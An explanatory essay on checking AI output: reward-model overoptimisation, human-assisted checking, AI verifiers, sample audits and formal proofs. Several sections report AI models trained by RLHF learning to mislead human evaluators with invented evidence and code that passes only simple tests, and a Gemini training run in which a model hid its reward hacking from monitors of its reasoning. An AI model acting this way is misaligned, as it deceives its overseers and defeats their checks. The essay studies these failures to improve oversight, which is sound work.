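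Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They also reported spending substantial time verifying its output and having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These are the scientists' own estimates, and a longer list of ideas isn't necessarily a loss, but the survey suggests that experiments and validation are becoming the limit on research.

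Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. After about a third of requests, the scientists followed up by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and they did so more often when a request called for more expertise. This is only a rough measure of checking, because it includes requests for better wording and leaves out anything a scientist checked outside the conversation.

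In laboratory science, reading an idea closely doesn't show whether it is true. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a microbiologist whose team had spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. The company's AI system, Co-Scientist, had no access to their unpublished result, but within two days it listed five possible explanations with theirs at the top. According to the article, having the idea early would have saved the team years, but they would still have had to test it.

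The same article describes a search for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. A Stanford researcher chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of the researcher's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's did. The company that makes the system chose these success stories, but they do show that an experiment can test a drug even if no one understands why it was suggested. Testing still takes time because the cells have to grow, even when a machine proposes drugs quickly.

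This limit may not apply in mathematics when a computer can check the proof. Even then, AI systems may produce results faster than mathematicians can absorb them, a problem one Google DeepMind researcher calls "proof indigestion".

### What makes a task checkable

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives Sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to check than to do. The grid is easy to check for a different reason from a drug or a phone, and each reason has its own limits:

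| How someone can check the answer | Examples | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A short calculation confirms it | A completed Sudoku, the factors of a number | Someone has to be able to state exactly what counts as right |
| A reader can confirm any flaw that a critic points out | A proof, a computer program | An answer with no known flaw may still be wrong |
| A trial shows whether it works | A drug, a weather forecast | Trials can be slow, expensive or too dangerous |
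| The checker redoes the work | A label on a conversation | This saves little time and is impossible if the work is beyond the checker |
| The checker's own reaction is the standard | How comfortable a phone is to hold | The checker can judge only what they notice |
| Only the producer has the information needed | A hash, a deliberately hidden backdoor | Judging can be harder than doing |

Most real work combines several of these. Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although people can quickly check whether it works. Anyone can see within minutes whether the photographs load, but checking that a stranger can't read your private messages is harder because it means considering every request that anyone could send.

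The alignment research that Leike hopes to automate also varies in how easy it is to check. Other researchers can rerun an experiment and see whether they get the same result. But a claim that a training method will keep a more capable system safe is harder to check, because it covers situations that nobody has encountered yet, some of which may be too dangerous to test.

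## When the system is trained to win the checker's approval

A claim that an AI system is safe becomes even harder to judge if developers have trained the system to make claims that people approve. In feature-based active learning, the proposer gets no reward when the checker says yes. S4 queried words whose label it could not predict, so any misleading candidate was an accident. Boecking and colleagues' strict version comes closest to seeking approval, because it proposes the rules a person seems most likely to accept. But it picks from a fixed list of one-word rules, so it has little room to find bad rules that are persuasive.

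A language model can write almost anything, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it on approval directly:

1. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until the formula 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) fits how often people prefer answer A to answer B. If A scores two points more than B, people should prefer it about 88% of the time.
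3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The reward model stands in for people because they can't read every answer the language model writes during training. Step 3 favours good answers to the extent that people recognise them, but it also favours any wrong answers that people tend to approve.

In the earlier example, 30% of answers are right, and checkers accept 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so 67% of accepted answers are right. Suppose the 20% is an average. Two-thirds of the wrong answers are obviously wrong and checkers never accept them, while the other third are convincing and checkers accept them 60% of the time. If training repeats the accepted answers and drops the rejected ones, the obviously wrong answers disappear and only the convincing ones remain. Checkers then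 accept 60% of wrong answers instead of 20%, even though they are as careful as before and nobody set out to fool them.

The effect on the accepted answers depends on whether the model can find right ones:

- If the model can answer 30% of the questions and has no chance on the rest, training can change only how it fails. The share of accepted answers that are right falls from 67% to 40%.
- If the model has a 30% chance on every question, training makes right answers more common as well. They rise to 67% of all answers and 76% of accepted ones.

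Even in the better case, approval has become weaker evidence, because a wrong answer now has a 60% chance of getting it.

### Pushing a reward model too far

Training can exploit the reward model's mistakes about what people prefer, as well as people's own mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the first kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

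One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues described the curve in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. Picking the best of n gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that, the gain in gold score is

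d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1.0 when the program chooses from about 150 answers, and falls to 0.75 when it chooses from 22,000. The researchers settled on the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d.

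Ordinary random error would not make the gold score fall. If a reward model's score were the true score plus unrelated noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, then choosing higher-scoring answers would keep raising true quality, but only half as much as the reward model's score. So either the noise was more extreme than normally distributed noise, or the small reward models were systematically wrong about the answers they scored highest.

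Gao and colleagues found that using a larger language model did not make over-optimisation worse. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring, although both models are very small by current standards.

Some later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning still fitted. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

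More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the true gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}),

where K is the limit on KL, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in the answers' true quality, and q is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a request. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling. Multiplying the comparisons by 500 adds only about 6.2 to the useful K, since log 500 ≈ 6.2. With q = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37%.

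The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge, and the results fitted the theory well. For the smallest reward model trained, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 57% for a straight line. A curve based on log M did almost as well, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the judge's verdicts.

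### When people are the ones misled

In these experiments the gold judge is right by definition. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human evaluators on tasks with known answers. On the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five hired evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

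For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on earlier evaluators' verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of users on the website ChatbotArena. For programming, the system was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

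| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier evaluators | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose, but the answers were barely more correct than before. With the first reward, people were wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-option question, which is worse than chance. If 30% of programs were correct and checkers accepted 95% of the correct ones, the rise in false acceptance on programming would reduce the share of accepted programs that are correct from 58% to 46%.

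The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the results. The programs had become harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One program written after RLHF passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and failed the student's first test. On the reading task, the arguments became more consistent and the invented evidence more believable. One evaluator cited the model's made-up economic statistics as a reason for agreeing with a wrong answer.

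Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for true correctness. It gave more right answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, probably caused the problem.

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reading results came largely from errors in the set-up. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding good. The language model was given a passage cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly. When the critics reran the original code, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

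Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preferences using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. They found milder flaws in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off. A tight limit on output length may also have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

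The size of Wen and colleagues' effect is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The two sets of results still fit the example above. Training mostly improved the answers when the model could find the right answer and the reward model had the passage, but it improved the arguments instead when neither had enough information. An overseer whose AI system does work beyond human understanding may be in a similar position to the reward model without the passage. The comparison is imperfect, because a very capable system might be able to find the right answer where Wen and colleagues' model could only guess.

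### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe how Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task as intended.

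Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

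If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the silence. This is one small run, but it shows how reading a model's reasoning can become a less useful check once training penalises what the reasoning reveals. Google cites the incident to explain why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

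### Does this cancel the advantage of checking?

Leike's plan to have AI systems do alignment research, with people judging the results, depends on how strong these effects are. In a 2022 online discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one critic objected that a system trained to write proposals that look promising will also learn to fool reviewers. On this view, "evaluation is not actually easier than generation" when the system is exploiting people's judgement.

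Another participant illustrated the worry with invented numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer, but only 2^100 of them would work. A system that chose at random among the promising ones would succeed about once in 10^30 attempts. Selecting harder for promise wouldn't help, because they all look promising already. The system would need some other pressure towards the truth.

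But this counting argument would apply equally to human researchers, since people also have far more ways to write something convincing than something true, yet much human research is sound. A defender of delegation in the same discussion pointed this out, and argued that it matters more which kind of document is easier to produce. Fooling reviewers is easier if they have only a few minutes, but if they have a long time and help from well-informed critics, doing good work may soon become the easier way to satisfy them. The critic replied that people writing their own proposals can examine the thinking that led to them, and that an AI system could more easily fake a convincing train of thought.

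Participants on both sides thought alignment research had less precise standards for a good answer than mathematics and computer science. In the discussion, Leike himself doubted that people could reject every bad proposal unaided, and he hoped that giving evaluators AI assistance would help. He worried less about wrongly rejected proposals, since a system can use more computing to replace them.

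Developers can also replace the reward model as the system improves. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold score rose before it fell, so developers can stop training near the peak, ask people to compare the improved model's answers, and train a new reward model. Meta did this with Llama 2, collecting new comparisons in batches as the model improved. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling doesn't rule this out, because their proof covers only cases where nobody uses information about the answers' quality to choose which pairs to compare.

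Fresh comparisons correct a reward model that no longer predicts people's choices, but they don't correct mistakes in the choices themselves. If people prefer a wrong answer because it contains invented statistics, they will probably prefer it in the next round too, and the new reward model will learn that preference more accurately. Collecting fresh comparisons therefore works best when people judge well but the reward model predicts their judgments badly.

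### Fresh checkers, held-out checks and limits

Bringing in new people has the same weakness. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were not the people whose preferences had trained the reward models, and the students wrote tests that had not been used in training. They were misled anyway, presumably because they checked answers in the same way as the people or tests that shaped the reward. A new checker is more useful with different information or more time. The reading dataset's correct answers, for example, came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit.

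Developers can also hold some checks out of training. The programming problems had 34 tests on average, and training rewarded only the two simplest, so the rest could expose programs that passed only the easy tests. A held-out check loses some of its value if developers keep using it to choose between versions of a model. Picking the best of 20 versions weakens the check far less than training directly against it, but the effect accumulates over repeated choices.

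The check must also work on the errors that training produces. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF model. Checking each item separately is not enough either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

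Finally, developers can limit optimisation by stopping early or by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Either limit also restricts how much the model can improve.

Choosing the limit requires some measure of true quality. Developers could have experts judge a sample of answers at several points in training and stop when the checker starts accepting a larger share of the wrong ones. Reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take roughly 300 answers known to be wrong at each point. For work that nobody can judge independently, developers would have to set the limit using easier tasks and hope that true quality peaks no sooner on the hard ones.

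## Helping people check, and letting AI systems check

Leike hoped to extend human judgement with critic models. One model does the work, a critic points out possible flaws, and a person decides which are real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) tested a version of this idea with language models that wrote critiques of summaries. People who could see the critiques found about 50% more flaws.

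McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, and the model learned from these examples. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

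False alarms take up time because every criticism is a candidate that someone has to check. If a check takes five minutes and one criticism in four is right, each real flaw takes 20 minutes to find, by the same v/p formula. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. People who gave feedback valued the reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but complained of nitpicking and misread papers.

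### Two studies in which help made little difference

Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment was also encouraging. People who answered difficult multiple-choice questions while talking to an unreliable language model did better than either the model alone or unassisted people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The successful strategy may have been to answer from memory where possible and otherwise accept the model's answer, which is simpler than questioning the model skilfully.

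That strategy can work without any checking. Suppose a person is sure of 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Together they score 30% + 70% × 70% = 79%, which is 9 points better than the model alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they score 96.5%, so the person adds only 1.5 points.

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that few participants could answer from memory, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In the first of two studies, 192 online workers each answered four two-option questions before and after talking to GPT-3.5. The model's answer was right for three of the four, and participants knew it was usually right. Half of the participants first read a model-written argument for each option.

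People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. The model was wrong in 192 cases, and people got 72 of those (37.5%) right. With their overall score of 71%, this implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases the model got right. Compared with the model alone, they gained about 9 points by correcting wrong answers (25% × 37.5%) and lost about 13 by overturning right ones (75% × 18%).

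More generally, if a fraction p of a model's answers are right, people checking them improve accuracy only if they correct wrong answers at more than p/(1 − p) times the rate at which they overturn right ones. That threshold is 3 times at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. A check that lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

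People who read both arguments scored 73% overall and those who didn't scored 69%, which was not a significant difference. Reading them did seem to help when the model was wrong. In 40 of the 72 successful corrections, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. In another 20, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation. Neither kind of correction would be likely with a model that makes a mistake and then defends it consistently, as the strong models in Zhou and colleagues' mathematics experiments did.

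The second study gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers at least $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of web research on each. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its argument, which again reached the right conclusion 75% of the time. Half also saw a list GPT-4 had written of points to research when checking that answer. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Among the first 67 people, those with the list did significantly worse (72% against 74%). The other 39 earned a $15 bonus for each right answer, and the list made no significant difference to their scores.

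A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer and also scored 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 of the others. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answer lowered scores, but it doesn't seem to have helped much.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Most claims in an argument can be true even if its conclusion is false, so confirming them can create unjustified confidence. For one Lojban question, the list included checking the translation of "At the funeral, I", but both options began with the same words, so confirming that translation couldn't help anyone choose between them.

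Experts also judged only about 40% of the list's points likely to help a non-expert, and people who followed the poor ones had less time for their own ideas.

### Better on average, worse on the errors

More recent models haven't removed the problem. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Groups of three unaided people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The groups and Sonnet often made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%.

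The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

| Help | Accuracy overall | When the model was wrong | When the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
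| Partly completed answers | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors, and correcting errors is the main reason to have them check. Unaided people missed about 10% of the unsafe detailed plans, while people with help missed 19% or 15%. Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of those who chose a suggestion picked the right one. People couldn't see how Sonnet ranked its suggestions, so they presumably found the wrong answer the most convincing.

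Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. They also tested rules for deciding, question by question, whether to use the person's answer or the model's. Across 260 set-ups, even picking the best rule for each set-up averaged 0.3 points worse than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

Other kinds of help look more promising. In a controlled study, people found more flawed explanations with *ExCritique* (2026), an interactive tool with visual displays of AI-written explanations, than with a simpler tool. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared several procedures, including debate and hearing from a single adviser, and found that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not do the same for weaker AI models. This fits the first of the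 two confirmation-bias studies, where arguments for both options helped when the model was wrong.

Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce anchoring in *VArify* by showing food scientists the evidence before the AI system's answer. Six scientists used the system and traced some errors to their source. But they couldn't notice that information was missing if the system hadn't retrieved it and they didn't already know it. Using a critic has the same limitation, because a person can judge each criticism but has to decide without help whether the critic has missed something important.

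### Why checking code is tedious

Programmers probably have more everyday experience of checking AI output than anyone else. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on coding agents has neglected the people who use them. Agents' changes are consistently longer than the reference solutions, even for agents that solve most of the problems, so programmers have more to read. The paper cites a survey in which nearly half of the developers who used AI tools did not trust the output, and two-thirds complained that half-finished solutions meant more debugging.

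Automatic tests should reduce the reading, but the agent usually writes the tests along with the code. Suppose a programmer asks for prices to be rounded up to the next cent, and the agent takes this to mean the nearest cent. It will probably write a test that expects $1.004 to become $1.00, and the wrong program will pass. Wang and colleagues point out that such tests are not independent evidence, because the user has to check the tests against the request as well as checking the code. They recommend evidence that people can take in quickly, such as a visual preview. A preview would show a badly placed button immediately, but it would show the rounding error only if it included a price like $1.004.

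### AI checkers trained on human verdicts

Developers can also hand most of the checking to other models and save people for the cases those models reject. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe how Meta produced training data this way for its image model SAM 3:

1. One model proposes a phrase, such as "striped cat", and SAM 3 draws a mask over each object that seems to match it.
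2. A checker accepts or rejects each mask.
3. Another checker judges whether any matching object still lacks a mask.
4. If so, a person adds, removes or redraws masks until the set is complete.

At first, people did all of this checking, on 4.3 million pairs of images and phrases. Carion and colleagues then used the verdicts to train versions of the language model Llama 3.2 to do steps 2 and 3. The table shows how many seconds people spent per pair on images of food and drink, a subject on which neither SAM 3 nor the AI checkers had been trained.

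| Method | Average | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw every mask | 90 | 236 | 71 |
| People start from proposed masks | 86 | 205 | 70 |
| People check in separate steps, then correct | 50 | 207 | 30 |
| AI systems check, then people correct | 23 | 152 | 6 |

Proposed masks alone saved almost no time. Dividing the work into separate checks saved much more, and adding AI checkers then more than doubled the speed. The averages assume that the object is absent from 88.5% of pairs, as in Meta's main dataset. Models need such pairs to learn not to find objects that aren't there. About three-quarters of the time the AI checkers saved came from these pairs. When the object was present, people still spent two and a half minutes on it.

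The AI checkers were about as accurate as individual people, with accuracy measured as agreement with the majority verdict of other annotators. They agreed with the majority on 77.7% of masks, compared with 75.0% for people, and on 81.1% of completeness checks, compared with 81.8%. A checker that had learned a mistake annotators share, such as confusing toilets with bidets, would therefore score well by repeating it.

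Carion and colleagues trained the checkers on more than 200 million examples, then refined them on about 10 million high-quality human verdicts. If each verdict took 3.5 seconds, as a check did in Open Images, 10 million would take people nearly 10,000 hours.

In new subjects, the mask checker usually matched people straight away, but the completeness checker usually did worse than people until it had trained on a few thousand examples from the subject. Noticing a missing object seems to be harder than judging a given mask, for AI checkers as well as for people. Video was harder still, and even when people did all the checks, starting from proposals took 40% longer than working from scratch, although it found 9% more objects.

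Smaller projects can train a useful checker with much less data. To filter masks on aerial photographs, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RSReasoner*, labelled 5,000 of them by hand. General-purpose models mostly accepted too many masks. The reported scores imply that GPT-5.5 accepted 95% of the good masks in a test set but also 72% of the bad ones. After training on about 4,000 of the human labels, the open model Qwen3.6-27B accepted 89% of the good masks and 26% of the bad ones.

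A checker may also need careful design. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built one that judges whether an AI agent has completed a task on a website. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and it wrongly passed 1–8% of failed attempts, compared with at least 22% for one earlier checker and at least 45% for another. One change was to write the criteria for success before the checker saw what the agent had done, because criteria written and applied in the same step tended to fit the agent's behaviour. The human designer spent three weeks improving the checker over 32 rounds, while an AI research agent given the same job reached 70% of the designer's quality in about a day.

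However, masks and website tasks are fairly easy to judge. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of machine learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their choices. They also favoured specific detail and conventional practice, even when those features contained the flaw. Real proposals don't come with a corrected copy to compare against, so the models would probably do worse in practice. Before relying on an AI checker, people have to judge whether the new work is similar enough to work the checker has assessed reliably.

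### Several checkers with the same blind spot

If one AI checker is unreliable, developers can use several. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, which has a language model write many answers to a question and uses up to 33 other models to choose one. Some of these checkers are much better than others, so a weighted average of their scores can pick right answers up to 11 percentage points more often than a plain average.

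Finding the weights would normally take thousands of labelled answers. Weaver instead estimates each checker's accuracy from how the checkers agree with one another, much as weak supervision did with film-review rules. People need to label only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often the answers are right. Choosing among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, Weaver was right 87.7% of the time on average, about as often as OpenAI's stronger o3-mini.

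Like the film-review method, Weaver assumes that the checkers err independently. Suppose that 30% of answers are right, and each checker accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right.

| Checks | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| One checker | 67% |
| Three checkers, independent errors | 98% |
| Three checkers, but 10% of wrong answers fool all of them | 78% |
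| Three checkers that always make the same errors | 67% |

In the third row, each checker is as accurate as before, but adding checkers cannot reduce false acceptances below 10%. Shared errors also distort the weights, because checkers that agree on a mistake look more reliable than they are.

Using models from different developers should make their errors less alike. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one model's answer is to another. The second model reads the answer and assigns a probability to each token. The score is

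exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token)),

where T is the number of tokens. If the answer is a single token, the score is 1.25 when the second model gives it a probability of 80%, and 50 when it gives it 2%. A high score suggests a mistake, even if the first model was confident.

The researchers measured how often a wrong answer scored higher than a right one, where guessing would give 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average was 73%, compared with 59% for a score based on the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be much more capable. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another developer, the wrong answer scored higher 90% of the time.

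The method failed when the models had the same gaps in their knowledge. When Qwen-7B checked trivia answers from Mistral-7B, a model of almost equal accuracy, wrong answers scored higher than right ones only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Using Mistral's own uncertainty as the score raised this to 85%. These models are tiny by current standards, but Shi and colleagues found that much larger ones share errors too. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. A person may therefore catch mistakes that a second model would miss, even if the person is less accurate overall.

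### Auditing a random sample

People can estimate how many errors get past all these checks by auditing a random sample. After filtering masks automatically, Zhang and colleagues had people inspect all 165,023 that remained, and about 11% failed. A language model then wrote a question about each surviving mask, such as which house was most likely to flood. It also checked the questions and kept 106,610. People then audited a random sample of 6,523, and 295 (4.5%) failed.

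Because the sample was random, it also gives an estimate for the questions that nobody read. If a share q of a sample of n items fails, the standard error is

√(q(1 − q)/n),

which is 0.26 percentage points here. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.0% to 5.0%, or between 4,300 and 5,400 bad questions in the whole set. With the same failure rate in a sample of only 300, the interval would be 2.7% to 7.5%. The size of the full dataset hardly matters, so the same 6,523 checks would have been almost as informative about 100 million questions.

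The audit's figure of 95.5% is also close to what a smaller test of the AI checker predicted. On 503 questions that people had labelled, the checker accepted 34% of the bad ones and rejected 22% of the good ones. Most of the questions were good to begin with, so 95.7% of those it accepted were good.

Auditing a sample is useful only for work that the auditors can judge correctly themselves. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught only 44% of the errors that researchers had planted. If Zhang and colleagues' auditors had caught the same share, the true error rate would be about 10% instead of 4.5%.

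Random samples are also poor at ruling out rare disasters. If none of n sampled items fails, the error rate is probably below 3/n, so 3,000 items without a failure are enough to show that it is under one in 1,000. Showing that it is under one in a million would take three million. An error rate of 4.5% may be fine for training an image model, but an AI system that does something catastrophic once in 100,000 actions would usually pass an audit of 6,523 actions.

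### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including rare ones. In a formal proof, each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program called a proof checker tests every step. A false step fails whether the author was careless or trying to deceive. Training a model to get proofs accepted is therefore much safer than training it to win human approval, as long as the proof checker has no bug to exploit. Saad-Falcon and colleagues treat Lean, a widely used proof checker, as a perfect judge of the problems it can handle, but note that it can't process every mathematical proof.

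Writing formal proofs by hand is too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years. Language models can now write formal proofs, which could make formal verification practical for much more software. Sometimes the software will need repairing first, since a program with a bug may not have the property to be proved.

People can trust these proofs without reading them, but they do have to read the specification, which defines what the proof establishes. For a program that sorts lists, a first attempt at a specification might be "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. Adding "and contains exactly the same items as the input" rules that program out. Someone can read those two conditions in seconds, even if the program and its proof run to thousands of lines.

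Real specifications are harder to get right, partly because people easily assume they cover more than they do. Suppose a proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. This rules out a common source of security flaws more thoroughly than testing could, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of flaw, such as sending a private file to a stranger.

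A specification could forbid that too, but someone would have to define "private". If the definition left out a folder of medical records, the proof would still succeed and the records would be exposed. Mathematicians face a similar problem when they translate a theorem into Lean. When Lean subtracts 5 from 3 using natural numbers, the answer is 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. A careless translation could therefore turn a difficult claim into a trivial one, and the proof checker would accept a proof of the trivial claim.

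Critics can help here too. A model could search for a program that meets the specification but does something nobody wants, like the sorter that returns an empty list, and a person could easily confirm the problem. But no proof can show that the specification captures everything its writers care about, because they haven't written that down anywhere else. People have to judge that themselves. Some work has no adequate specification. For example, nobody has yet written a formal definition of a fair summary, or of a training method that keeps a more capable system safe.
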